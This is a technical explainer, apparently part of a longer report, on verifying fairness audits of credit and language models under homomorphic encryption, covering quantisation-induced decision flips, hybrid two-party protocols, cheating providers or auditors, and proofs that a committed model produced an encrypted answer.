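To use 4-bit integers, the provider divides the weights by a scale factor of 0.1 and the features by 0.2, then rounds.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
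|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.74 → 7 | −0.31 → −3 | 0.52 → 5 |
| Value | 1.8 → 9 | 2.6 → 13 | 1.0 → 5 |
| Product | 63 | −39 | 25 |

The products add up to 49. Multiplying by both scale factors gives 49 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98, and the bank refuses the loan. Most of the error comes from rounding 0.74 down to 0.7.

The total also needs more bits than its parts. With weights from −7 to 7 and features from 0 to 15, the sum of three products can range from −315 to 315, which takes 10 bits (the accumulator width). A layer with 768 inputs would need 18 bits. If the accumulator is too narrow, the total wraps around and becomes meaningless. *SHE* (2019) stored weights in 5 bits but needed 16 for the sums, and saved time by starting with narrow additions and widening them by one bit at each level.

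In TFHE, a wide accumulator also requires a large lookup table, with 1,024 entries for a 10-bit total. *Inhibitor Transformers and Gated RNNs for Torus Efficient Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) used a software library that then allowed 128 entries, and larger tables take longer. The provider can shrink the table by rounding off the lowest bits first, as *Neural Network Training on Encrypted Data with TFHE* (2024) does. In the loan example, removing three bits means rounding to multiples of 8. The totals 49 and 50 then both become 48, so the table can't separate a score of 0.98 from one of 1.00, and the bank's cut-off falls in the middle of a step 0.16 wide.

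Removing connections from the network also keeps the totals small. Rounding a finished network to fewer than 7 or 8 bits made it less accurate, so *Deep Neural Networks for Encrypted Inference with TFHE* (2023) removes connections during training, which again leaves the provider with new weights.

Too few binary places can also make a polynomial inaccurate. The degree-4 replacement for ReLU above uses 12, so its coefficients are −5, 484, 2,048 and 1,664, each divided by 4,096. With only eight places, the first coefficient would round to zero, removing the x⁴ term. The polynomial would then give about 9.6 at x = 7, instead of 6.8. Chielle and colleagues avoid this by choosing the best coefficients among those the format can represent. For their quadratics, which have only three coefficients, this improved accuracy by just 0.21 percentage points over ordinary rounding.

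### How many decisions change

A quantised model's accuracy can hide most of the changed decisions, just as an encrypted model's can. The accuracy changes by

(mistakes corrected − mistakes introduced) / number of inputs

as *HiFA4* (2026) points out. In Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, an 8-bit version of the image network ResNet-50 corrected 102 mistakes and introduced 114 on 7,854 images. Its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points, but it gave a different answer on 4.07% of the images, or about 320. The other hundred or so went from one wrong answer to another.

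Rane converted five public models using the standard settings of four software tools and compared every decision with the original model's. The table shows some of the 8-bit results.

| Model and task | Tool | Change in accuracy (points) | Changed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, images | ONNX Runtime | −0.15 | 4.07% |
| ResNet-50, images | LiteRT | −0.42 | 2.42% |
| DeiT tiny, images | LiteRT | −0.06 | 3.65% |
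| MobileNetV3, images | ExecuTorch | −2.57 | 10.19% |
| EfficientNet, images | TensorRT | −84.25 | 98.13% |
| DistilBERT, sentiment | ExecuTorch | +0.05 | 0.26% |
| DistilBERT, sentiment | LiteRT | +0.05 | 0.67% |
| DistilBERT, sentiment | ONNX Runtime | −0.93 | 1.75% |

The 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision changed no decisions, and those at 16 bits changed at most 0.33%. DistilBERT's sentiment task has two possible answers, like a loan decision, while the image models choose among a thousand classes, so DistilBERT's lower rates are probably a better guide to a loan audit. Rane worked alone and tested default settings, which a careful provider could improve on.

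Flip rates are higher for language models quantised to 4 bits. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that accuracy usually stayed within 1% of the original, but with one 4-bit method, 8–16% of answers flipped on MMLU, a difficult multiple-choice test, and 3–6% flipped on an easier one. Llama-2-70B, a large model at the time, still flipped on 3–8% of answers. These models are old, but quantisation still changes answers by the same mechanism.

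Most flips occur where the original model's top two classes were close. In Rane's experiment with DeiT, 84% of the LiteRT flips fell in the tenth of the images where they were closest. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work which found that quantisation harmed language models most where the original model's confidence was already low. In the badly damaged models, such as EfficientNet, confident answers flipped too.

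### What this does to the parity gap

Let η₁ be the share of group 1 on which h and h′ disagree, and η₀ the same share for group 0. Each disagreement moves one applicant from approval to refusal or back, so a group's approval rate can't change by more than its η. In the worst case the two groups' rates move in opposite directions, which gives

|gap of h′ − gap of h| ≤ η₀ + η₁

If the models disagree on 0.5% of each group, the gap in approval rates can move by 0.01, the amount by which the bank failed the loan audit. If one approval in group 1 becomes a refusal and one refusal in group 0 becomes an approval, the approval rates become 81/200 and 61/200. The gap is then 0.10, and the model passes without anyone cheating.

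Usually some flips cancel out. A disagreement of 4% in each group would mean 16 flips among the 400 applications, and the bound allows a shift of 0.08. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, a typical shift is √16/200, or 0.02, which is still twice the amount that mattered in the loan audit. A larger sample would reduce the typical shift, but only if the flips are random.

Rounding may affect groups differently. If it lowers most scores slightly, the group with more applicants just above the cut-off loses more approvals. In *Disparate Impact on Group Accuracy of Linearization for Private Inference*, Das, Romanelli and Fioretto (2024) studied a related method, removing many of a network's ReLUs to speed up private inference. In a small example with artificial data, removing half of them lowered overall accuracy from 99.3% to 99.0% and minority accuracy from 93% to 88%. They found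 the same pattern in face-recognition networks, where the largest group's accuracy hardly changed. They attribute this to smaller groups tending to lie closer to the decision boundary and the network fitting them less well to begin with. They also describe a change to the final training step that reduces the difference. These results concern accuracy, not approval rates, and removing ReLUs is cruder than approximating them, but they are a good reason to measure η₀ and η₁ separately.

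A provider could also exploit its freedom in the conversion. Many 8-bit methods set their scale factors from a few hundred sample inputs. When Rane repeated the ONNX Runtime conversion of ResNet-50 with a different sample, the two versions classified 3.44% of the images differently. A provider could make dozens of versions, all using the documented method, and commit to the one with the smallest gap on its own data. The auditor can prevent this by specifying the method and choosing the sample inputs itself.

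Canaries can also produce false alarms if the auditor collected their expected answers from the public service, because those answers come from h while the private test returns answers from h′. If h and h′ disagree on 0.5% of inputs, the chance that at least one of fifty canaries wrongly suggests fraud is about 22%, rising to about 87% if they disagree on 4%. Choosing canaries with clear-cut answers should reduce false alarms.

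### Safety tests

Safety audits often test whether a language model refuses harmful requests, and quantisation can change that too. According to *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025), earlier studies found that quantised models can lose safety behaviour they acquired in training while still scoring well on ordinary measures of text quality, and that some weaknesses appear only in the 4-bit version. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can weaken a model's tendency to refuse or unintentionally strengthen it.

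*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews the evidence on quantising finished models and finds it inconclusive. Results differ between methods, and larger models seem to behave more consistently. The review also finds that training a model for quantisation tends to weaken its safety behaviour, whereas *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) found that the same kind of training reduced disagreements in smaller classifiers. An auditor therefore can't assume that an adapted model errs on the safe side, or that a method that preserves ordinary answers also preserves refusals.

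### Remedies

The most direct remedy is for the provider to commit to the adapted model, h′, and deploy it, so that the audit applies to the model customers use. For quantisation this is often reasonable, since many companies already run 8-bit models to save money. The commitment must also cover the scale factors and rounding rules, not just the weights. If h′ uses only integers, an exact scheme such as BFV reproduces its decisions, whereas CKKS leaves a little noise. In the HELOC network the noise was about a billionth, too small to change the decision for almost any applicant.

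Deploying a polynomial network is harder to justify. The provider would give up accuracy so that an auditor can test the model, and customers would be exposed to overflows that the ReLU version never had. Proven ranges remove the overflow risk, but so far they limit the provider to fairly small networks.

If the provider wants to keep h, someone has to bound how far h′ can differ from it. A proven bound on the difference in scores is best. Suppose a bank approves applicants who score above zero, and the scores from h′ are always within 0.0000038 of those from h, as for the HELOC network with GELU. The decision could change only for applicants whose scores are that close to zero, and there will hardly ever be one. With the ReLU version's bound of 0.75, a large share of applicants might be in doubt. The auditor can't run the verification program, which requires the weights, and so would have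 to trust the provider or demand a further proof.

Alternatively, the auditor can measure the disagreement on a sample. If the two models agree on all of 600 applicants from one group, the auditor can be 95% confident that η for that group is below 0.5%. If this bound holds for both groups, the gap can shift by at most 0.01, so the auditor should tighten the tolerance from 0.10 to 0.09 and pass the bank only if the gap for h′ is within it. A gap between 0.09 and 0.11 would not show whether h meets the original tolerance. With a disagreement of 4% in each group, only a gap of 0.02 or less would pass, and many fair models would fail.

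Rane suggests checking the inputs on which the original model is least certain. Of the 200 images in a separate pool on which ResNet-50 was least certain, 51 flipped in the LiteRT version, compared with 10 of 200 random ones. Testing such inputs is a good way to detect that two versions differ, but it overstates how often they do, so it can't replace the random sample for estimating η. The provider would also have to select the inputs, because only the provider knows how close each decision was.

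The third possibility is to test both models. The auditor tests h′ privately, and the provider runs h and h′ openly on a second, non-secret set of inputs, proving that the answers come from the committed models. The second set should resemble the audit set, or the disagreement measured on it may not apply to the audit set. If the audit inputs are neither personal nor hazardous and the auditor doesn't want to reuse them, it can reveal them after receiving the private answers and ask for h's answers to them. The provider must commit to both models before the audit starts. Revealing the inputs in this way gives the auditor the actual gap of h, so the private test mainly serves to stop the provider from preparing for the questions.

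For a small credit model, I expect deploying an integer version to be the easiest of these options, if the provider is willing to change its service. A provider that wants to keep its ReLUs can compute them exactly in a two-party protocol instead of approximating them with polynomials, which leaves only the rounding to account for.

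## How do hybrid protocols divide the computation?

A hybrid protocol computes a network's weighted sums with homomorphic encryption (HE) and uses other two-party methods for steps that HE handles badly, such as ReLU. The auditor and the provider compute every layer together, and neither sees the values passed between layers. They need three tools besides HE.

### Secret shares

Two parties hold a number in additive secret shares if each has a random-looking number and the two add up to the real one. Modulo 1,000, the number 5 could be split into 364 and 641, because they sum to 1,005, which reduces to 5. Neither share alone reveals anything about the number. To add two shared numbers, or multiply one by a public constant, each party performs the same operation on its own shares without sending anything.

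To multiply two shared numbers, the parties use a multiplication triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c, all in shares. Suppose the shared numbers are 4 and 3 and the triple is 6, 2 and 12. The parties reveal only the differences 4 − 6 = −2 and 3 − 2 = 1, which are harmless because a and b are random. The product is then

c + (−2) × b + 1 × a + (−2) × 1 = 12 − 4 + 6 − 2 = 12

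Both differences are now public, so each party can compute its share of this sum alone. Every multiplication takes one exchange of messages and a new triple. *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023) notes that CrypTen, the software it builds on, gets its triples from a trusted dealer. A real provider and auditor would have to produce the triples together in advance, so timings from such software can omit a lot of work.

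### Oblivious transfer

In an oblivious transfer, a sender offers two messages and the receiver gets one. The sender doesn't learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the other. In one construction, the receiver sends two public keys, generated so that the receiver can know the private key for only one of them. The sender encrypts one message with each key, so the receiver can decrypt only one message.

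This is enough to multiply one party's secret number by the other's secret bit. Suppose the provider has the number 30 and all arithmetic is modulo 1000. The provider picks a random number, 812, and offers 0 − 812 = 188 and 30 − 812 = 218. If the auditor's bit is 1, it takes 218, and 218 + 812 = 30. If the bit is 0, it takes 188, and 188 + 812 = 0. Either way, the provider's 812 and the number the auditor took are shares of the product.

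### Garbled circuits

A garbled circuit computes any function built from logic gates. For each wire, the provider invents one random label that stands for 0 and another that stands for 1. For an AND gate, it then encrypts the correct output label under each pair of input labels:

| Provider's bit | Auditor's bit | Labels needed to open the row | Label inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | K and M | Q (means 0) |
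| 0 | 1 | K and T | Q (means 0) |
| 1 | 0 | R and M | Q (means 0) |
| 1 | 1 | R and T | W (means 1) |

The provider shuffles the four encrypted rows and sends them to the auditor with the label for its own bit. The auditor fetches the label for its bit by oblivious transfer, so the provider doesn't learn the bit. With R and T, the auditor can open only the last row. That row contains W, which the auditor uses as an input to the next gate without knowing which bit it stands for. The provider reveals which bits the labels stand for only for the final output.

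A circuit needs very few exchanges, whatever its length, but the provider has to send a new one for every use. Each AND gate takes 32 bytes with current methods. A ReLU on shared numbers needs roughly three AND gates per bit, to add the shares, replace negative numbers with zero and split the result again. For the 43-bit numbers in *EncFormer*, that would be about 4 kB per ReLU.

### One layer, step by step

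Suppose the first layer of a small loan network computes 3 × income − 2 × debt − 1 and debt − 2 × income, then applies ReLU to both. For an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 3, the sums are 5 and −5, and ReLU turns them into 5 and 0.

| Step | The auditor holds | The provider holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The auditor encrypts the features and sends them | 4 and 3, and the key | Its weights, and ciphertexts of 4 and 3 |
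| 2. The provider applies its weights under HE | | Ciphertexts of 5 and −5 |
| 3. The provider subtracts random masks and returns the ciphertexts, which the auditor decrypts | 364 and 788 | 641 and 207 |
| 4. Both compute ReLU on the shares | 887 and 470 | 118 and 530 |
| 5. The auditor encrypts its new shares, and the provider adds its own | | Ciphertexts of 5 and 0 |

The provider can now apply the second layer's weights. In step 3 the auditor decrypts only masked numbers, and in step 4 both parties get new random shares, so the auditor never sees the 5 or the −5. After the last layer, the two parties can compare the score with the cut-off using their shares and reveal only the decision to the auditor.

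Step 5 also makes bootstrapping unnecessary, because the auditor's new ciphertexts have little noise and a full modulus. *EncFormer* never needs a multiplicative depth above 10.

The ciphertexts in step 3 can still reveal weights through their noise and their public halves, as in the earlier loan example. Here the auditor gets ciphertexts back after every layer, so the provider must scramble them each time. In *EncFormer*'s conversion, the provider only adds a random mask to the values, which wouldn't be enough by itself.

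Because the auditor takes part in every layer, it also learns more about the architecture. *CrypTFlow2* (2020) can hide filter sizes and whether a layer is convolutional, but still reveals more than systems that use HE alone.

### From GAZELLE to Cheetah

GAZELLE (2018) introduced this division for image networks, with garbled circuits for the activations. DELPHI (2020) moved the encrypted part to before the query. Take the sum 3 × income − 2 × debt for the same applicant:

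1. Before the query, the auditor picks random masks of 50 and 20 and sends them encrypted.
2. The provider computes 3 × 50 − 2 × 20 = 110 under HE, subtracts a random 641, and returns the result. The auditor decrypts 469.
3. For the query, the auditor sends 4 − 50 = −46 and 3 − 20 = −17 unencrypted.
4. The provider computes 3 × (−46) − 2 × (−17) + 641 = 537 in the clear.

The shares 469 and 537 add up to 6 modulo 1000, which is the correct sum. The total work is no smaller, but the auditor waits less for each answer.

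*Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2022) also describes DELPHI's tool for trading accuracy against speed, which automatically generates networks that mix DELPHI's two methods. An auditor who wants to test the original model would have to make sure that one of these networks hasn't replaced it.

*Cheetah* (2022) made both halves more efficient. For the activations, it replaced garbled circuits with comparisons based on a more efficient form of oblivious transfer. It computes weighted sums without rotations by reading them off a product of polynomials. If the features are encoded as 4 + 3X and the weights, in reverse order, as −2 + 3X, the product is −8 + 6X + 9X², and the middle coefficient, 6, is the weighted sum. The other coefficients, −8 and 9, are useless to the auditor. *Nimbus* (2024) criticises such sparse encodings because they waste communication and computation.

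### Protocols for language models

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to run privately. *BOLT* (Pang, Zhu et al., 2024) identifies the size of the models and their large matrix products as the main obstacles. BumbleBee followed in 2025. *Breaking the Layer Barrier* (Xu, Lu et al., 2025) presents BLB, which combines neighbouring operations so that the data switch less often between ciphertexts and shares.

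*EncFormer* compares these systems on BERT-Base with 128 tokens. The column headings give the connection's speed and the time a message takes to travel there and back. A round is an exchange that the parties have to wait for.

| System | Rounds per layer | Traffic | 1 Gbps, 0.3 ms | 400 Mbps, 4 ms | 100 Mbps, 4 ms | 100 Mbps, 80 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 18 | 63.6 GB | 15.5 min | 18.5 min | 77.9 min | 122.7 min |
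| BumbleBee | – | 5.8 GB | 4.3 min | 6.2 min | 11.6 min | 21.3 min |
| BLB | 30 | 3.0 GB | 2.5 min | 3.8 min | 6.6 min | 13.2 min |
| *EncFormer* | 7 | 2.2 GB | 2.1 min | 2.9 min | 4.6 min | 8.9 min |

These figures are rough. Those for the older systems come from their own papers, which used different hardware, and *EncFormer* calculated its network delays instead of measuring them between distant sites. BOLT's numbers also aren't quite consistent, since sending 63.6 GB at 100 Mbps would take 85 minutes.

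The round counts also understate how often the parties exchange messages. Raising the delay from 4 to 80 milliseconds adds 4.3 minutes to *EncFormer*'s time. That corresponds to about 3,400 round trips, or some 280 per layer, so each of the seven rounds in a layer must involve dozens of messages.

### Which step causes the traffic

The 2.2 GB for *EncFormer* covers only softmax and the activation function GELU. In BERT-Base, about 7.1 million values go through these two functions, so each value takes around 310 bytes of traffic, although a share is less than 6 bytes long. Some of this traffic comes from comparisons, because the sign of a shared number depends on all the bits of both shares, which the parties have to work through together. Multiplications add to the traffic because the parties must also shorten each fixed-point product.

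Softmax normally begins by finding the largest score. The parties can do this as a knockout tournament, which takes seven rounds of comparisons for 128 scores. *SHAFT* (Kei and Chow, 2025) notes that the number of rounds this search needs grows with the logarithm of the input length.

Switching between ciphertexts and shares adds more communication. *EncFormer* estimates 0.21 GB for its own run and 0.49 GB for BLB, assuming 256 kB per ciphertext. Those figures hardly support the emphasis that Xu and colleagues place on switching. But *EncFormer*'s own size formula gives nearly 8 MB for a ciphertext with the stated parameters, or about 1 MB if the provider first reduces the modulus as far as possible. With 864 ciphertexts per run, the conversions would add roughly 1 to 7 GB. The times in the table allow almost no time for transferring that much data, so they may be too low.

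*General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) goes further and removes ciphertexts from the online messages of the linear layers it covers. The parties instead exchange masked numbers about as small as the unencrypted values.

Traffic grows with the number of values that pass through the nonlinear steps. BERT-Large has twice as many layers as BERT-Base and is a third wider, so it has 2.67 times as many of these values. *EncFormer*'s traffic rises almost exactly in proportion, from 2.2 GB for BERT-Base to 5.8 GB for BERT-Large. Traffic grows faster with input length, since doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of attention scores.

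### Compared with HE alone

The best argument for using a hybrid protocol in an audit is that the model barely has to change. *CryptoGen* (2026), a hybrid protocol for generating text, gives this as a reason for its design. Two-party methods can compute comparisons exactly and fairly efficiently, so a provider can keep its model's ReLUs, apart from some rounding to fixed-point numbers.

Even an approximation is safer when the parties can compare values. BOLT's version of GELU returns x above 2.7, zero below −2.7, and the value of a polynomial in between. The parties compute the polynomial for every input but discard the result outside that interval, so a large error there doesn't pass to the next layer and grow, as it can in the purely polynomial networks that Kern and colleagues tested.

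Not every hybrid protocol makes use of this advantage. *EncFormer* replaces softmax with

(x + c)⁵ / R

where c and R are fixed numbers. This avoids the search for a maximum and the division, so softmax takes 3 rounds instead of BLB's 18, but the results no longer have to add up to 1. Normalisation also gets a fixed scale. The provider must retrain the model for each task to make up for these changes. Accuracy on RTE, a test of textual inference with 277 items, was 70.03%, compared with 72.56% for the standard model. The protocol with the least traffic in the table thus brings back the problem of testing an adapted model, and an auditor might reasonably prefer a slower one that changes less.

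Speed used to be another argument for hybrids. *EncFormer* compared its design with two HE-only systems using the same encryption library. BERT-Base took 623 seconds with THOR, more than half of it for bootstrapping, and 344 seconds with Powerformer. The hybrid took 180 seconds on the fastest connection and 218 on the slowest. This comparison used CrypTen for the shared steps, so the times may not include producing triples.

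Better software has since made HE alone faster than the hybrid protocols in the table. You et al. ran THOR's algorithm on one A100 in 24.6 seconds. The best hybrid time is about two minutes, on the same type of processor and with a faster library than in the THOR comparison. With HE alone, the auditor can also upload its ciphertexts and disconnect, whereas a hybrid protocol requires both sides to stay online, and a slow connection delays every layer. At present, I would choose a hybrid for its accuracy in reproducing the model, not its speed.

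### An auditor that cheats

*CrypTFlow2* noted in 2020 that all earlier work on two-party neural network inference had assumed semi-honest parties. Most later designs make the same assumption, and *EncFormer* lists stronger protection as future work. The assumption is convenient because a party in these protocols can change its shares without the other noticing.

In the loan example, the auditor held 887 as its share of the first neuron's output. If it encrypts 888 instead, the second layer receives 6 instead of 5. If that layer computes the final score and the auditor learns it, the auditor sees the score change by exactly the weight attached to that neuron. The auditor can repeat this for every neuron to recover the layer's weights, then work backwards through the network. Ordinary queries don't give it this access to the inner layers.

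MUSE (2021) described an attack of this kind and a protocol to prevent it, and SIMC (2022) pursued the same goal more efficiently. The basic defence attaches a tag to each of the auditor's shares. Suppose the provider secretly picks 7 and 55, and the auditor receives the share 364 with the tag 7 × 364 + 55 = 2603 → 603. To pass off the share as 365, the auditor has to raise the tag by 7, but it doesn't know that number, and real tags are too long for it to guess.

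The parties also have to carry the tags through the linear layers, which roughly doubles the work there. In *SIMC 2.0* (2022), the provider runs a consistency check after the last layer and releases the output only if the check succeeds. This protocol still assumes that the provider follows the rules, so it would help protect the provider's weights but would not stop the provider from falsifying an audit.

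### A provider that cheats

The provider can cheat just as easily. It can enter a different set of weights, or add 10 to its share of every final score so that more applicants pass the cut-off. The auditor's shares look random in either case.

General-purpose protocols such as SPDZ and MASCOT tag both parties' shares and split the secret tagging key between the parties, so neither can forge a tag. They must also check the triples, because a party could corrupt them in advance. Wong and colleagues describe the overhead for inference as very high, so their system, PrivaDE, shrinks the model and runs only part of it as a secure computation.

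Dong and colleagues propose a method with much less overhead that keeps a semi-honest protocol and checks its answers. The client submits several copies of each real query, adds public samples whose correct answers it knows, and shuffles everything. The client rejects the results if copies get different answers or if the model does badly on the public samples. The server can't read the inputs, so it doesn't know which queries are copies of each other.

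The Fusion paper reports that Fusion was 48 times faster than LevioSA, an earlier protocol with security against malicious parties, and used 31 times less communication. Inference on the image network ResNet-50 took 8.7 minutes and 10.1 GiB of communication over a long-distance connection. This was slightly faster than the semi-honest protocol used for comparison, presumably because Fusion runs on a more efficient semi-honest protocol. Fusion adds overhead because each copy and each public sample needs a complete private inference.

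Fusion was designed for customers who worry about random or low-quality answers, and its checks are not enough for a fairness audit. The provider could enter the lenient model that approves two more people in group 0. This model would pass both checks because it gives every copy of an application the same answer and its accuracy on public samples is almost unchanged. To rule this out, the auditor has to know which weights the provider entered.

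### Tying the weights to the commitment

If the parties hold the weights in shares, they can use the polynomial check from Arc. That check needs only additions and multiplications by public numbers, so each party can do nearly all of it alone. In the earlier example, the weights 3, 5 and 2 and the random value 10 gave 2,530. Suppose the shares are as follows:

| Weight | Auditor's share | Provider's share | Multiplied by |
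|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 | −38 | 10 |
| 5 | 77 | −72 | 100 |
| 2 | 18 | −16 | 1,000 |

The auditor gets 410 + 7,700 + 18,000 = 26,110 and the provider gets −380 − 7,200 − 16,000 = −23,580, for a total of 2,530. The parties have to open only this one masked number, however many weights there are, and the provider proves that it matches the commitment, as in Arc. Tags on the shares prevent either party from changing a weight between the check and the audit.

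Lycklama and colleagues found this check up to 10,000 times faster than checks based on hashes or on commitments that allow computation. It took seconds to minutes for models of up to 85 million parameters, but they measured those times with three servers, and it would take longer between two parties who distrust each other. The parties need to run the check only once per audit.

The larger overhead comes after the weights are split into shares, because every linear layer then multiplies two secret values, which takes multiplication triples. In the hybrid protocols in the table, the provider instead multiplies ciphertexts by weights it holds in the clear. With shared weights, the parties can mask the weights once and reuse the masked version for every applicant, so later messages grow only with the inputs. They still need new triples for each applicant, and each has to check that the other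 prepared them honestly.

If the provider leaves its weights unencrypted, the online phase takes less computation, but the auditor cannot tell which weights produced the ciphertexts it receives. The provider would have to prove, for each ciphertext it returns, that it used the committed weights.

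## How can a provider prove that the committed model produced the encrypted answer?

Such a proof deals with ciphertexts, not with applicants. The provider can't read the auditor's inputs, but it has every ciphertext the auditor sent and knows every operation it applied to them. In the loan example, it received two ciphertexts and returned a third:

| Ciphertext | Public number | Masked value |
|---|---|---|
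| Income (received) | 2,318 | 6,627 |
| Debt (received) | 5,904 | 1,626 |
| Score (returned) | 5,146 | 6,529 |

The provider claims to know weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant c that match its commitment and satisfy two equations modulo 10,000:

2,318 × w₁ + 5,904 × w₂ = 5,146

6,627 × w₁ + 1,626 × w₂ + 100 × c = 6,529

For a neural network, the provider must prove that running the agreed architecture with the committed weights on the input ciphertext gives the output ciphertext. If this claim is true, the auditor decrypts the committed model's answer, apart from the noise that CKKS leaves. A provider that secretly mixes in a more lenient model for one group can't prove the claim, because it performed a different computation.

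The provider has to show that it has weights that match the committed hash and produce the answer, not just that such weights exist. A hash is far shorter than the weights, so countless sets of weights share each hash, and some of them would probably fit almost any answer. The proof therefore needs what cryptographers call knowledge soundness, which means that one could in principle extract the matching weights from any provider that reliably convinces the auditor. Like the commitment, the claim also has to cover the adapted model's polynomials, scale factors and rounding rules.

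### One random check for a whole matrix product

Most systems prove such a claim with a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge). This proof is much shorter than the computation, and the auditor can check it without exchanging further messages.

A single matrix product shows where the savings come from. Suppose a layer computes, without encryption, 3 × income − 2 × debt and income + 4 × debt for three applicants. The provider sends all six results. The auditor picks random multipliers, say 5, 2 and 7, only after receiving them, and uses the multipliers to combine the three applicants' incomes and debts into one income and one debt.

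| | Applicant A | Applicant B | Applicant C | Blend (5A + 2B + 7C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 2 | 6 | 66 |
| Debt | 3 | 5 | 1 | 32 |
| First sum | 6 | −4 | 16 | 134 |
| Second sum | 16 | 22 | 10 | 194 |

If the six results are right, applying the layer to the blended applicant must give the blended results. It does, since 3 × 66 − 2 × 32 = 134 and 66 + 4 × 32 = 194. If the provider had reported −3 instead of −4 for applicant B, the blended first sum would have been 136, and the check would have failed. False results pass only if their errors cancel out. With multipliers drawn at random modulo a prime p, the chance of that is at most 1 in p.

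The auditor can blend the two sums in the same way. With multipliers of 3 and 1, they become 3 × 134 + 194 = 596. If the layer's weights are a and b for the first sum and c and d for the second, all six results now depend on one equation:

198a + 96b + 66c + 32d = 596

The auditor knows every number in the sum except the weights. Several kinds of commitment let the provider prove the value of such a sum without opening the commitment, as the provider in Arc proved the value of its committed polynomial at 10. Instead of getting the multipliers from the auditor, the provider can also compute them as a hash of everything it has claimed so far. If it changes a result, it gets different multipliers. This makes the proof non-interactive, and other people can check it later.

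For a model with several layers, the provider can work backwards, reducing a claim about the last layer's outputs to a claim about one random combination of the previous layer's outputs. It repeats this step until the only claims left are about the inputs and the weights. This method is called GKR, after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum.

The same random blending works on ciphertexts. Riasi, Guajardo and Hoang (2024) use it in vPIN, the system presented in *Privacy-Preserving Verifiable Neural Network Inference Service*. Proving a convolution with a 3 × 3 filter on an encrypted image took 28 seconds for both 32 × 32 and 256 × 256 pixel images. Without the blending, the proof for the larger image would have taken about 18 days. An audit should benefit similarly, because the model applies the same weights to every applicant's data.

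### Why encrypted computations are hard to prove

How well the blending trick catches errors depends on the modulus. The loan encryption works modulo 10,000. If the provider adds 5,000 to a result, any even multiplier turns the error into a multiple of 10,000, which counts as zero, so half of all random multipliers would hide it. Modulo the prime 10,007, only a multiplier of zero would hide the error.

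Most SNARKs calculate modulo one large prime. CKKS and similar homomorphic encryption schemes use a modulus that is a product of several smaller primes, and they shrink it by dropping one prime at a time. A SNARK can emulate this arithmetic, but only with a lot of extra computation. *Verifiable FHE via Lattice-based SNARKs* (Atapoor, Baghery and colleagues, 2024) noted that the most efficient proof systems needed primes of about 256 bits, while homomorphic encryption typically uses primes of about 30 bits.

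Cascudo, Costache and colleagues (2026), in *Batch, Pack, and Prove*, keep the composite modulus but restrict the random multipliers to a set in which the difference between any two members has an inverse, so an error can't vanish the way 5,000 did. The set can't have more members than the smallest prime factor of the modulus. With 45-bit primes, that limit is too small for cryptography, so they run one of their tests three times.

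Rounding is harder to deal with. After multiplying two encrypted values, the provider has to divide by the scale. Without their masks, the income and debt above are 401 and 298, and their product is 119,498. Dividing by 100 and rounding down gives 1,194. A proof system that can only add and multiply can't check this directly, so the provider supplies the quotient and a remainder of 98, and the proof confirms that

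119,498 = 100 × 1,194 + 98

But a quotient of 1,000 and a remainder of 19,498 satisfy the same equation, so the provider must also prove that the remainder lies between 0 and 99. A common range check splits the number into digits and shows that each digit appears in a table of permitted ones.

Every coefficient of a ciphertext polynomial has its own remainder. The polynomials that Cascudo and colleagues use have 8,192 coefficients, which is small for HE. Key switching, which follows each multiplication of two ciphertexts, adds more range checks because it splits the coefficients into pieces. In the group's earlier system, published in 2025, a range check on 1,024 polynomials required committing to at least four extra lists of about 8 million entries each.

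The amount of data is also a problem. Cascudo and colleagues say a single polynomial takes up 100 to 600 KB, and a ciphertext has two. The provider must prove operations on the whole ciphertext, even if the auditor encrypted only a few numbers.

### Making the proof under encryption

The provider can avoid most of these difficulties by proving the calculation on the hidden numbers, such as 3 × 4 − 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, which is simpler than proving the operations on ciphertexts. It can't see the inputs (4 and 3) or the answer (5), but it can compute the proof under HE, just as it runs the model. The auditor then decrypts both the answer and the proof, and checks the proof against the answer.

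A proof made under encryption doesn't have to cover rounding or key switching, and it is faster. *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data* (Tremblay Thibault, Walter and Zhang, 2026) still proves the ciphertext operations, because a proof made under encryption gives no more privacy than HE without a proof.

Such a proof is also of no use to outsiders, since only the key holder can check it. If an auditor announces that a proof was invalid, neither the provider nor an appeal body can tell whether that is true. Cascudo and colleagues mention a workaround in which the auditor publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it did the check correctly. By contrast, anyone can check a proof about ciphertexts, which would make it much easier to establish who was at fault in a failed audit.

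Cascudo and colleagues also point out that the method can't support CKKS. The proof needs exact equations, but CKKS results are approximate, so a score of 5.07 would fail an equation that requires 5. The provider would have to use BFV or BGV instead. That may be acceptable for a small credit model, but it rules out nearly all recent systems for large networks.

### What a rejection can give away

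Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023), in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, describe a more serious danger, in which a malicious provider returns a ciphertext that decrypts properly for some keys and fails for others. Finding out whether the auditor accepted the result then answers a yes-or-no question about the key. After enough questions, the provider can work out the whole key and read every input encrypted with it. Researchers have developed practical attacks of this kind for all the major HE schemes. Even if the auditor never announces a rejection, a repeated query or a sudden silence can reveal just as much.

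The auditor can check a proof about ciphertexts before decrypting anything, using only the ciphertexts, the commitment and the proof. The provider has all three, so it could predict the verdict and learns nothing from it. If the proof is made under encryption, the auditor has to decrypt first, so its verdict can depend on the hidden data. According to *Northstar* (Yeoh, Eloul and colleagues, 2026), this approach leaks at least one bit.

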